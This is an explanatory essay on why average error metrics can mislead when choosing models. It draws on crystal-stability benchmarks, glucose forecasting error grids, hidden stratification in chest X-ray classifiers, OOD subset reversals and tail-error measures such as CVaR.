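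*A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes Matbench Discovery, a benchmark built around deciding whether a crystal is stable. A stable crystal can't lower its energy by separating into other known materials. For each composition, researchers calculate the lowest energy that known materials, or mixtures of them, can reach. These energies form the convex hull, and a crystal counts as stable only if its energy is on or below the hull.

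The test crystals come from swapping chemically similar elements into known crystals. A model receives each new crystal before its atoms have settled into their resting positions and predicts its energy after they settle. The hull always comes from DFT energies, not the model's predictions, according to Matbench Discovery's *Crystal Stability Prediction Metrics*. An error of 0.05 eV per atom in the predicted energy therefore shifts the crystal's distance from the hull by the same amount.

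About 33,000 of the 215,000 test crystals are stable. A model's precision is the share of its stable predictions that are correct, and its recall is the share of the stable crystals it identifies. The F1 score combines them as 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. The table lists some of the published results in order of MAE, in eV per atom. The baseline predicts the mean for every crystal when scored on MAE and R², and assigns labels at random when scored on the other metrics.

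| Model | MAE | R² | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eSEN-30M-MP | 0.033 | 0.822 | 0.804 | 0.861 | 0.831 |
| CHGNet | 0.063 | 0.689 | 0.514 | 0.758 | 0.613 |
| M3GNet | 0.075 | 0.585 | 0.441 | 0.803 | 0.569 |
| Wrenformer | 0.110 | −0.018 | 0.345 | 0.719 | 0.466 |
| CGCNN+P | 0.113 | 0.019 | 0.392 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Baseline | 0.124 | 0.000 | 0.154 | 0.232 | 0.185 |
| MEGNet | 0.130 | −0.248 | 0.452 | 0.585 | 0.510 |
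| CGCNN | 0.138 | −0.603 | 0.436 | 0.605 | 0.507 |

MEGNet and CGCNN have higher MAEs than the baseline, yet they classify crystals better than Wrenformer and CGCNN+P. CGCNN+P is CGCNN trained with extra, slightly distorted copies of the crystals, which lowered the MAE by 18%. But more of CGCNN+P's predictions lie close to the hull, where, as Riebesell and colleagues explain, even small errors change a crystal's classification. The published rates imply that CGCNN+P found about 2,900 more stable crystals than CGCNN but misclassified almost 10,000 more unstable ones as stable.

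Even an accurate model produces many false positives here, partly because unstable crystals outnumber stable ones by more than five to one. eSEN-30M-MP misclassifies only 3.8% of the unstable crystals as stable, but these roughly 6,900 crystals make up a fifth of all those it predicts to be stable. The test crystals are also most concentrated near the hull. Riebesell and colleagues use the term "triangle of peril" for the region where a model's average error exceeds the distance to the hull. Finally, the models are biased towards predicting stability. They are more likely to misclassify a crystal 0.2 eV above the hull as stable than one 0.2 eV below it as unstable, perhaps because their training data contain unusually many stable materials.

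A laboratory with a limited budget can avoid much of this risk by first checking the crystals with the lowest predicted energies relative to the hull. Of all the crystals that the potential eqV2 predicted to be stable, 77% were, compared with about 97% of the 10,000 it ranked as most stable. Counting only the top-ranked crystals can also change the order of the models. CHGNet has a higher MAE than eqV2 and lower precision over the whole test set, but higher precision at the top of its list.

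### Whether the two rankings have converged

On the Matbench Discovery leaderboard as of late November 2026, the rankings by MAE and F1 are nearly the same, with a rank correlation of about 0.99 across the 49 listed models. The best model, DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT, has an MAE of 0.017 eV per atom and an F1 of 0.935.

Much of this agreement was already present in the 2025 results, where the rank correlation was 0.95 across all 19 models but only 0.07 among the seven with the highest MAEs. All 49 models now listed are interatomic potentials, whose rankings on the two measures mostly matched from the start. The list no longer includes the older models that predict energy alone, whose rankings differed most.

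Models with the same MAE can differ in usefulness. MatterSim and Orb v3 both have an MAE of 0.024, and both classify 1.8% of unstable crystals as stable. But MatterSim misses 17% of the stable crystals and Orb v3 misses 9%, a difference of about 2,500 crystals. Choosing by RMSE would mean picking MatterSim, the worse model here, because its RMSE is 0.068 and Orb v3's is 0.078.

A correct prediction of stability also doesn't mean that a laboratory can make the crystal. The benchmark compares each candidate with materials already in the database. Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2023) note in an earlier version of the paper, *Matbench Discovery*, that only about 20,000 of the 33,000 stable crystals remain stable when they are also compared with one another.

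### Blood glucose and the Clarke error grid

For people with type 1 diabetes, a sensor under the skin estimates blood glucose every few minutes, and a model can forecast levels over the next hour. Glucose below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) is low and can lead to confusion, seizures or coma. Glucose above 180 mg/dL is high. Treatment aims to keep at least 70% of readings between these limits, so dangerous lows are a small part of the data.

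Suppose 3% of readings are low and a model has an RMSE of 20 mg/dL across all glucose levels. If its RMSE on the low readings rose to 30, its overall RMSE would rise only to 20.4. But a 30 mg/dL error can turn a true value of 60 into a forecast of 90, which looks normal. Even with a spread of 20 mg/dL, the formula gives a 31% chance that a true value of 60 will be forecast above 70.

William Clarke and colleagues addressed this problem for home glucose meters in *Evaluating clinical accuracy of systems for self-monitoring of blood glucose* (1987). Their error grid plots each estimate against the reference value and divides the plot into five zones by clinical consequence. *Noninvasive Glucose Sensing In Vivo* describes them as follows.

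| Zone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Within 20% of the reference value |
| B | Off by more than 20%, but without leading to wrong treatment |
| C | Likely to lead to unnecessary treatment |
| D | A dangerous low or high that appears normal |
| E | A low that appears high, or a high that appears low |

On Clarke's grid, an error of 30 mg/dL falls in zone A if the true value is 200 and the estimate is 230, but in zone D if the true value is 60 and the estimate is 90. The Diabetes Technology Society (DTS) designed a grid in 2024 to replace Clarke's. *Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes* (2026) explains that the DTS grid's zones run from no risk to extreme risk.

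The percentage of estimates in each zone is still an average over mostly normal readings. *Uncertainty-aware fourier-encoded attentive Bi-GRU for non-invasive blood glucose estimation* reports 99.1% of estimates in zones A and B. The remaining 0.9% were all in zone D, at the low and high extremes where the model had little data. A count restricted to lows would be more informative. *Deep learning-based blood glucose prediction in pediatric type 1 diabetes patients* comes closer to this by counting missed lows separately from missed highs. For 60 children with automated insulin pumps, nearly all zone D errors in forecasts 10 minutes ahead were missed lows.

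*MetaboNet-Bench* (Jeffries, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods of forecasting glucose for people who use insulin pumps. One baseline extended the trend of the last 15 minutes in a straight line. Its RMSE for forecasts 30 minutes ahead was the worst of the eight, at 30.6 mg/dL, compared with 19.95 mg/dL for the best model, GluForecast. But in the lowest glucose range, this baseline had the smallest error.

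That doesn't make the straight line the safest method, because Jeffries and colleagues sorted the forecasts by the true glucose value. A method that extends every fall will look good when only real lows count, since the comparison leaves out its false lows, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. On the DTS grid, which includes every forecast, 2.59% of the straight line's forecasts fell in the three most dangerous zones, about five times GluForecast's 0.53%.

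### Warnings of low glucose

A fairer test counts both missed lows and false alarms. Namazi and Shakeri (2026), in *From Prediction to Practice*, ran such a test on patients from four clinical trials. An alarm sounded if any forecast value in the next hour was below a cutoff. For each model and trial, they tuned the cutoff on separate patients to give about two false alarms per patient per day. They defined a low as three consecutive readings below 70 mg/dL and counted it as caught if an alarm came at least 15 minutes before it began.

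Each entry below gives the RMSE in mg/dL for forecasts 60 minutes ahead, followed by the share of lows those forecasts caught. The forecast in the last column assumes that glucose will stay at its latest value.

| Trial (ages) | Model with the lowest RMSE | Model that caught most lows | No-change forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLP3 (14–71) | AttenGluco: 22.0, 88.8% | DLinear: 23.1, 91.6% | 27.9, 74.6% |
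| DCLP5 (6–13) | GRU: 30.7, 55.1% | AttenGluco: 31.1, 60.4% | 37.9, 42.5% |
| PEDAP (2–5) | GRU: 29.5, 49.5% | GRU: 29.5, 49.5% | 37.7, 30.0% |
| IOBP2 (6–79) | GRU: 24.1, 79.3% | DLinear: 26.4, 85.5% | 31.2, 66.5% |

In every trial, the no-change forecast had the highest RMSE and caught the fewest lows, so large differences in RMSE did match differences in warnings. Small differences were less reliable, and the model with the lowest RMSE caught the most lows in only one trial. Some of these reversals may be chance, but in IOBP2 the confidence intervals for GRU and DLinear don't overlap, and both models gave about 2.22 false alarms per day on the test patients.

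Namazi and Shakeri also trained one network, PatchMLP, with two objectives. The second, Glimmer, penalizes errors more heavily when glucose is low or high. It increased the share of lows caught in all four trials, although RMSE rose in two of them. In the PEDAP trial, the share rose from 38.9% to 48.2% while RMSE barely changed, from 31.3 to 31.1 mg/dL. *Glycemic-Aware and Architecture-Agnostic Training Framework for Blood Glucose Forecasting* (2025), which introduced Glimmer, reports that detection of lows and highs improved for two other networks while their RMSE also fell, by an average of 24.6% and 8.4%.

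Even the overall share of lows caught hides differences. On average across the four trials, eight trained models caught 49.5% of the lows that began within 30 minutes of an insulin dose from the pump and 67.6% of the others. The share was lower after a dose in all 32 combinations of model and trial, though only 19 of the differences were statistically clear.

### When a better average is enough

A smaller σ reduces the chance of a wrong decision at every margin m except zero. Halving σ from 0.05 to 0.025 lowers the chance from 2% to 0.003% when m is 0.10, and from 42% to 34% when m is 0.01. On the crystal leaderboard, the share of wrong decisions fell from 18.8% to 2.0% as the MAE fell from 0.075 eV per atom for M3GNet to 0.017 for the current leader.

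The argument requires errors near the limit to be centred on zero. Suppose a case is 0.05 above the limit. An unbiased model whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 puts it on the wrong side 16% of the time. A second model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.02, but it predicts 0.04 too low on average. Its RMSE is 0.045, lower than the first model's 0.05, yet it puts the case on the wrong side 31% of the time. A user who knows about the bias can correct for it by moving the cutoff, as Namazi and Shakeri did when they tuned their alarms.

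Cases very close to the limit will always be uncertain, but mistakes there may matter little. A glucose level of 69 mg/dL is hardly more dangerous than 71. The user can choose the smallest margin at which a mistake would be serious and check whether σ is small enough for it. Keeping the risk of a mistake at that margin below 1% requires a σ of less than about 0.43 times the margin.

For a patient who must not miss a fall to 50 mg/dL, the margin is 20 mg/dL and σ must be below about 8.6 mg/dL. GluForecast's RMSE is 6.9 mg/dL for forecasts 10 minutes ahead, 10.4 for 15 minutes and 20 for 30 minutes. If its errors were unbiased, normally distributed and equally large at every glucose level, it would miss a fall to 50 mg/dL 0.2%, 3% and 16% of the time, respectively. The real risk is probably higher, because Jeffries and colleagues found larger errors at low and high glucose. The model's average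 error may be low enough for a warning 10 minutes ahead, but that leaves little time for sugar to take effect.

Even a very small σ on past data doesn't show that a model is accurate enough to guide a decision if that decision changes how the inputs relate to the outcome. An automated pump gives more insulin when glucose is high or rising, so in its records larger insulin doses are followed by higher glucose, although insulin lowers glucose. Namazi and Shakeri trained seven models on simulated records of this kind and then changed the pump's background insulin delivery. One model, DLinear, can't respond to insulin at all. Four hours after the change, the other six predicted the correct direction of its effect on glucose in less than 10% of cases.

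## When the model with the best average is the worst for a subgroup

Large insulin doses in a pump's records are a misleading cue for high glucose because they usually accompany it but don't cause it. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, describes a similar cue, an irrelevant marking on one hospital's X-rays that happens to appear with a certain disease. A model that relies on the marking may do well at that hospital but miss the disease at another that doesn't use it.

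Most of the evidence on misleading cues concerns classification, where a model chooses a label instead of predicting a number. If each wrong label counts as an error of 1, the MAE is the share of wrong labels and accuracy is 1 − MAE. High accuracy can therefore hide a weak subgroup just as low MAE can, and it did so for the face classifiers.

### How a misleading cue improves the average

Suppose model A examines the lungs and is right about 85% of patients at every hospital, while model B looks only at the marking.

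| Hospital | Patients whose marking matches their diagnosis | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 95% | 85% | 95% |
| Second hospital | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Third hospital | 70% | 85% | 70% |

At the second hospital, B still has the better average, but it is wrong about all of the 10% of patients whose marking is misleading. Anyone who compares averages won't notice the problem until the third hospital.

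The same thing can happen with RMSE. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) analyses a linear model in which some inputs help to determine the true value y, while others are noisy consequences of it. For example, let y be a reliable measurement x plus random variation with a standard deviation of 1. A model that predicts x has an RMSE of 1 everywhere. If the training data also include a cue s, equal to y plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best linear prediction becomes 0.2x + 0.8s, and the RMSE falls to 0.45. But if the standard deviation of the cue's noise rises to 2 in a new setting, the same formula has an RMSE of 1.61, which is worse than predicting x alone.

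Training for a low average error rewards models for using such cues. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) identifies two imbalances in training data that each make linear models rely on these cues, even when the task is easy to learn without them. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists cues that other researchers have found in practice, including image textures, backgrounds and rare words.

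Reducing a model's reliance on cues can worsen its average performance on familiar data. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) tested a way to reduce this reliance in models that learn which of two answers people prefer. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.2% on familiar data but rose from 71.0% to 81.1% on data where the cues carried no information. Selecting by accuracy on familiar data would favor the version that relies more on the cues.

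### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) give the best-known medical example in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They use "hidden stratification" to mean that a data set contains unrecognized groups of cases, and a model may perform better on some of these groups than on others.

They examined a neural network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. One of its tasks was to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), which doctors commonly treat by inserting a tube called a chest drain. The drain shows up on the X-ray. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and found that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without drains. The radiologist then labelled which test images showed drains, and the team scored the network separately on images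 with and without them.

| Measure | All collapsed lungs | With a drain | Without a drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Precision | – | 0.90 | 0.60 |

AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with the condition than to a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the test set, 80% of the images with collapsed lungs showed a chest drain, which is the treatment, so treated patients dominated the overall AUC. The model performed worst on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis because an untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless.

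The AUCs are better evidence of this than the precision figures. Collapsed lungs are presumably much more common among patients with drains, which would raise precision in that group even for a model that did not use the drains.

A model can also do badly on a subgroup without any misleading cue. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a hip fracture model that had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of the 643 fractures. It found only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures, a less common type. Cervical fractures were 13% of the total but about seven of the twelve that the model missed. In a third data set, of bone and joint X-rays, the weakest subgroup was degenerative joint disease, but the original labels had marked only 60% of those cases as abnormal, so the low score may partly reflect bad labels.

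These results come from older models, and later work shows that the chest-drain failure is avoidable. In *BMJ Open* in 2021, Oakden-Rayner, Jones and colleagues tested a commercial model trained to detect many findings on chest X-rays. Its AUC for an ordinary collapsed lung was 0.981. It did about as well in every subgroup they checked, including those defined by chest drains, though they allowed an AUC difference of up to 0.05.

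### Accuracy on the line

Misleading cues would matter less if models with better averages on familiar data also did better in new settings. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) provides the strongest evidence that they often do. Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks, and tested each one on new examples from its training source and on data from a different source.

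On many pairs of data sets, the two accuracies fell almost exactly on a line once Miller and colleagues had rescaled them with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) ≈ k · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + constant

If k is 0.7 and the constant is zero, a model with 97.7% accuracy on familiar data would score 91.9% on new data, and one with 84.1% would score 75.8%. Both do worse on the new data, but their ranking stays the same. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly collected version of it, the line had an R² of 0.997. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the same line.

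In one of these tests, Miller and colleagues measured how accurately models classified later satellite images from whichever region of the world each model handled worst. Across 162 models, accuracy on familiar images predicted this worst-region accuracy with an R² of 0.984. In that case, choosing the model with the best average was also a good way to choose one for the worst region.

The line did not appear in Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from several hospitals used to test how well models detect breast cancer that has spread. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. Miller and colleagues also showed mathematically that, for a simple two-class problem, the line holds if the change in the data is independent of the models being tested, but can fail if an adversary who knows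 the models chooses the change.

### Evidence for a reversed line

A weak correlation makes the familiar average a poor guide to accuracy on new data, and a negative one means that models with better averages tend to do worse there. Teney and colleagues found negative correlations on Camelyon17 when they retrained the last layer of ten existing networks for between one and ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions with higher accuracy on familiar slides tended to have lower accuracy at the new hospital. The pattern vanished when they plotted all ten networks together and kept only the versions trained for ten passes, which may be why earlier studies missed it.

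Teney and colleagues also found negative correlations of varying strength on four of five other data sets, but they say it is hard to estimate how common reversals are. Their results don't refute Miller and colleagues, who followed CIFAR-10 models throughout training and found that the models stayed on the line.

*Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that misleading cues bend the relationship between two subgroups' accuracies into a moon shape, rather than a straight rising or falling line. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that a reversal, where models that are more accurate on familiar data are less accurate on new data, required wrong training labels as well as a misleading cue. When models learned to recognize digits with colour as the misleading cue, the two accuracies rose together if few training labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions if many were.

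### How OODSelect searches for a reversal

An overall correlation is also an aggregate, so a positive one could hide a large group of cases in which the correlation is negative. In an MIT study, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (NeurIPS machine-learning conference, 2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues looked for such groups.

The researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each task. For chest X-rays, they trained 1,800 models on four public collections to detect whether an image showed any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth collection. For other tasks, the new data were tissue slides from new hospitals, photographs from a new wildlife camera, sketches instead of photographs, and online comments about different demographic groups.

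Their method, OODSelect, starts from a table that records whether each model was right about each new case. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning data from a different source than the training data.) It gives case j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to minimize

correlation(familiar accuracy, accuracy on the weighted cases) + λ · (S − Σ sⱼ)²

The correlation is calculated across the models. The second term keeps the total weight close to S, the number of cases to select. The researchers repeated the search for many values of S and called a subset reversed if its correlation was −0.3 or lower. The table gives the largest reversed subset for each task. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few models with extreme values can't dominate it.

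| New data | Correlation, all cases | Largest reversed subset | Correlation in subset | Rank correlation in subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
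| Wildlife photographs | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

### What the range of 6% to 75% means

Marzyeh Ghassemi, the study's senior author, told Jarvis that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". Those percentages are the subset sizes in the table, with 77% rounded to 75%. On these subsets, models with higher accuracy on familiar data *tended* to do worse, which is a weaker result than the best model coming last. At a correlation of −0.3, accuracy on familiar data accounts for only 9% of the variation between models. For the sketches and hospital 5, the rank correlation is positive, so models that ranked higher on familiar data also tended to rank higher on the subset.

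Ghassemi's description fits a smaller subset of the chest X-rays well. In that subset of 30,000 images (42%), both correlations were −0.99, so the order of the models was almost exactly reversed.

The size of a subset on which the ranking of models reverses is weak evidence by itself, because the search for that subset can leave out the cases on which the better models do best. Suppose two models are tested on 100 cases. Both are right about 75, only the first is right about ten, only the second is right about five, and neither is right about the remaining ten. The first model wins by 85 to 80. If we drop six of the ten cases that only the first got right, it loses by 79 to 80. It is then the worse model on 94% of the data, even though those cases may have no characteristic that distinguishes them from the six we dropped.

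Salaudeen and colleagues therefore had to show that the disagreements they found were not just chance. They used 60% of the models to search for subsets, 20% to choose among the results and the last 20% to calculate the correlations in the table. Disagreements specific to individual models would not have carried over to models not used in the search. The reversal also held, though less strongly, when the search and the final test used different families of neural network. Random subsets of reasonable size kept strongly positive correlations.

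To check that they hadn't just collected difficult or mislabelled cases, the researchers also selected the cases that the most models got wrong. Among these cases, the correlation was usually near zero. This check is less conclusive than the others, because when nearly every model fails on a case, there is little variation left to correlate. In somewhat larger selections of hard cases, the correlation fell to −0.44 for chest X-rays and −0.51 for hospital 5. Wrong labels can make the correlation negative, because a better model is more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong for it. They may explain part of the result.

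In their preprint, Salaudeen and colleagues wrote that the positive overall correlation "is often" an artifact of combining different kinds of cases. In the conference version's abstract, they weakened "is often" to "can be."

### Whether a hospital could recognize the subset in advance

The researchers calculated the final correlations using models they had held out of the search, but on the same images the search had selected. The result shows that those images share something that affects many models alike. It doesn't provide a rule for deciding whether a new patient's X-ray belongs to the group. A hospital also couldn't run the search before using a model, because OODSelect needs the correct diagnosis for every new case and the predictions of hundreds of models.

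Salaudeen and colleagues looked for recognizable traits in the chest X-ray subset. "Pleural Other", a category of findings about the lining of the lungs, appeared in 68% of the subset and 61% of all cases. The subset also differed in sex, race and the presence of medical devices. They conclude that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions and on those with an enlarged central chest cavity. But a difference of seven percentage points is too small to identify the subset, and some patients with a pleural condition will fall outside it. Ranking the models on all patients with the condition would test that conclusion more directly, and a hospital could repeat that test.

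Looking for unusual images doesn't work either. The researchers used a general-purpose image model to select the new images that differed most from the training images, and the correlations were often positive. They also asked AI models what set the subsets apart. The answers included "extreme weather conditions" for the sketches, and the researchers judged those answers inconsistent.

A hospital without diagnoses for its new patients can test whether the line holds with a method from *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), which compares how often pairs of models agree on familiar data and on new data. If those rates fall on a line, the accuracies should too, and the model with the best accuracy on familiar data is the one to choose. However, the test is least dependable when there is a misleading cue, which is when a hospital would most need it. *Accuracy on the Curve* found that agreement and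 accuracy follow different curves in that case, and *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that current methods for predicting accuracy on new data fail when strong misleading cues define the subgroups.

Checking subgroups that doctors already know to be important is more practical. The chest-drain failure was easy to measure once a radiologist had labelled the drains. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises developers to test relevant subgroups separately, including patient groups and types of scanner, and notes that such tests are important for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. These tests require records of which group each case belongs to. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that failures don't always match the information developers have, and *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via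 Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) attributes some to properties of the image signal that no clinical record contains. Automated searches can look for subgroups without using such records, but they can find false ones.

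## Measures that locate concentrated errors, and what they cost

Several measures are highly sensitive to failures that barely change an average. The table shows their values for the two models tested earlier on 1,000 inputs. Model A has an error of 0.15 on every input, while model B has an error of 0.1 on 990 inputs and a much larger error on the other ten.

| Measure | A | B (ten errors of 1) | B (ten errors of 5) |
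|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.150 | 0.109 | 0.149 |
| 95th percentile | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 99th percentile | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 99.5th percentile | 0.15 | 1 | 5 |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 0.15 | 0.28 | 1.08 |
| Mean of the worst 1% | 0.15 | 1 | 5 |
| Maximum | 0.15 | 1 | 5 |

### Quantiles and the cumulative error curve

For each size t, the cumulative error curve gives the share of errors no larger than t, so it shows every quantile at once. A's curve jumps from 0 to 100% at 0.15, while B's jumps to 99% at 0.1 and reaches 100% only at 1. The curves cross, so the better model depends on the user's tolerance. B meets a tolerance of 0.12 on 99% of inputs and A meets it on none, but A meets a tolerance of 0.2 on every input.

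The area between the curve and the 100% line equals the MAE. For B, this area consists of a block 0.1 wide and 100% high and a strip 0.9 wide and 1% high. The strip represents the whole failure, but it adds only 0.009 to the area and is easy to miss on an ordinary plot. Plotting the share of errors above t on a logarithmic scale makes the strip visible.

A single quantile misses any failure rarer than the share of errors above it. It is also unstable when the failure rate is close to that share. B's 99th percentile is 0.1 in the table, but if B fails on 1% of all inputs, another random test set of 1,000 would contain more than ten failures about 42% of the time, and the 99th percentile would then be 1.

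Ranking models by a high quantile of their errors can reverse the order given by the mean or median. *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry* (Janssen, Branca and Buck, 2026) compared neural networks that replace slow calculations of the chemistry of gas in space. Because the amounts of different substances span many orders of magnitude, the paper measured errors in powers of ten. On one of its four data sets, MultiONet had a lower mean error than LatentNeuralODE (0.61 versus 0.69) but a much higher 99th percentile (5.96 versus 3.32). One in a hundred of MultiONet's predictions was off by a factor of about 900,000 or more, compared with about 2,000 for LatentNeuralODE. On another data set, the network with the lowest median relative error had a 99th percentile of 2.80, compared with 0.83 for its closest competitor.

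### The maximum and the mean of the worst errors

The maximum error reveals any large failure in the test set, but it depends on a single case. One faulty reference value can determine it, and it tends to rise with the size of the test set because a larger set is more likely to include a rare failure. Janssen and colleagues instead tuned their networks to lower the 99th-percentile error. They argue that tuning for the maximum focuses on a few rare failures at the expense of most predictions, and that users can catch those failures another way and run the slow calculation for them.

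The mean of the worst errors depends less on any single case. In finance, the average loss in the worst α share of outcomes is known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). For n test errors, it is

CVaR(α) = (sum of the αn largest absolute errors) / αn

When α is 5%, the worst 50 of B's errors are ten of size 1 and 40 of size 0.1, so the CVaR is (10 + 4)/50 = 0.28. Unlike a quantile, CVaR always rises when the errors in the worst share get larger. When α is 100%, CVaR equals the MAE. The milder form of B has a higher CVaR than A for every α below 18%.

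CVaR(α) is also an upper bound on the MAE of any group that makes up at least a fraction α of the test set, because no group that large can have a higher average error than the worst cases. So B's MAE can't exceed 0.28 on any group of 50 or more test inputs, however the group is defined. But the worst cases may have nothing in common, and some may be faulty measurements, so a high CVaR doesn't prove that the model is failing on any recognizable group. In the fungus study by Young and colleagues, the worst 10% of predictions were off by an average of about 112 species, four times the MAE, but linking them to thinly studied places required a separate comparison.

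### How many tests it takes

None of these measures can reveal a failure that the test set doesn't contain. A subset that makes up 1% of the inputs supplies about ten of 1,000 random test cases, and ten successes prove little. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests produce no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a failure, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This approximation is rough for ten tests, where the exact limit is 26%.

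Ruling out a failure rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests with no failures, or about 4,700 tests if one fails. If the 3,000 tests must come from a subset that makes up 1% of the inputs, a random test set would need about 300,000 cases. Evaluators can avoid most of that work by collecting cases directly from the subset, but they must then weight each group by its real share when they compute the overall average. The tests must also be independent, so 3,000 successive snapshots from one simulation provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent tests.

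### Errors by subset

Computing the MAE separately for each subset can show where a model fails, but only if the failures are concentrated in particular subsets. If B's ten failures are the only cases from one hospital, that hospital's MAE is 1. If they are spread evenly over five age groups of 200, every group has an MAE of 0.109, the same as the whole test set. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) suggests that groups based on recorded attributes, such as a patient's age or sex, often show only small differences in performance because these attributes don't capture the main causes of a model's errors. Evaluators also need to define subsets by what a user would know before the outcome, to avoid the forecaster's dilemma.

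Automated methods search for weak subsets, or error slices, without needing a list of candidate groups. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the task as finding a group whose average loss exceeds the overall average by a set margin and whose members are similar enough for a person to interpret the group. Like other tests, the search needs data that the developers didn't use for training.

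Researchers often test these tools on weak groups they already know about. *CB-SLICE* (2026) introduces a new tool and compares it with Domino, GEORGE, Spotlight and HiBug2. For one of its scores, it takes the group proposed by a tool that best matches each known group, then counts how many of the proposed group's ten likeliest members belong to the known group. This score measures how well a tool finds real weaknesses, but it doesn't penalize the tool for also proposing groups that aren't weak.

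### Why searches find false patterns

Suppose B's ten failures occurred at random, so no group is really weaker than the others. If an analyst divides the 1,000 inputs into 100 groups of ten, in ten unrelated ways, then on average about four of the resulting 1,000 groups will contain two or more failures. Those groups will have an MAE of at least 0.28, more than two and a half times the overall MAE, but B would do no worse on new inputs from them than on new inputs from other groups.

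*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) used half of the test questions to find patterns in a language model's wrong answers and the other half to check them. In one test, the model had to find codes in linked tables. Its error rate was higher on questions that required three lookups than on those that required one, by 67 percentage points in the first half and 48 in the second. The pattern appeared in both halves, but a gap that stands out in a search tends to be smaller in fresh data.

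They also shuffled the errors on 115 questions from a public benchmark, so that any pattern would be false, and tested 41 properties of the questions. Their method found at least one pattern in 23% of the shuffles, and at least one passed the check on held-out questions in 8.5%. With the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for testing many hypotheses, these figures fell to 4.6% and 1.4%.

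Strict checks also miss real patterns when the data are scarce. In simulations with similar numbers of questions, the method confirmed a real difference of 10 percentage points less than 4% of the time. The difference had to reach 36 to 47 points before the method confirmed it in 80% of simulations. Finding no weak subset in a small test set is therefore limited evidence that the model has none.

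A search can work well when the failure is clear. *Where Is My Physics Wrong?* (2026) describes a method that finds the region where a physical model lacks a mechanism. On a test problem with a known fault, the method, with a check on separate data, detected the fault every time and raised no false alarms. Correcting the model only in the flagged region lowered its forecast RMSE from 1.35 to 0.78, while correcting it everywhere lowered the RMSE to 0.92.

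### Flagging doubtful predictions

A user can also keep a model with known weaknesses and try to recognize doubtful predictions before the true values are available. Given a tolerance ε, the ideal detector flags an input x when

P(|error| > ε given x) > γ

where γ sets how much risk the user accepts. If this probability is the same for every input, no detector can do better than guessing. Flagging therefore depends on failures being concentrated in inputs that a detector can recognize.

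Altieri, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Norms*, estimated the distribution of possible outcomes or errors for each input, then trained another network to compensate for flaws in those estimates. They tested the resulting detectors of bad predictions on eight standard data sets. On data about ship engines, where 2.6% of predictions were bad, meaning their error exceeded the tolerance, the best detector caught 90% of the bad predictions while flagging 11% of the good ones. On data about a power plant's output, where 6.4% of predictions were bad, catching 90% of them meant flagging 67% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 predictions, a user would have to check about 685 to catch 58 of the 64 bad ones. The AUC on the power plant data was only slightly higher than that of simpler detectors (0.73 compared with 0.71).

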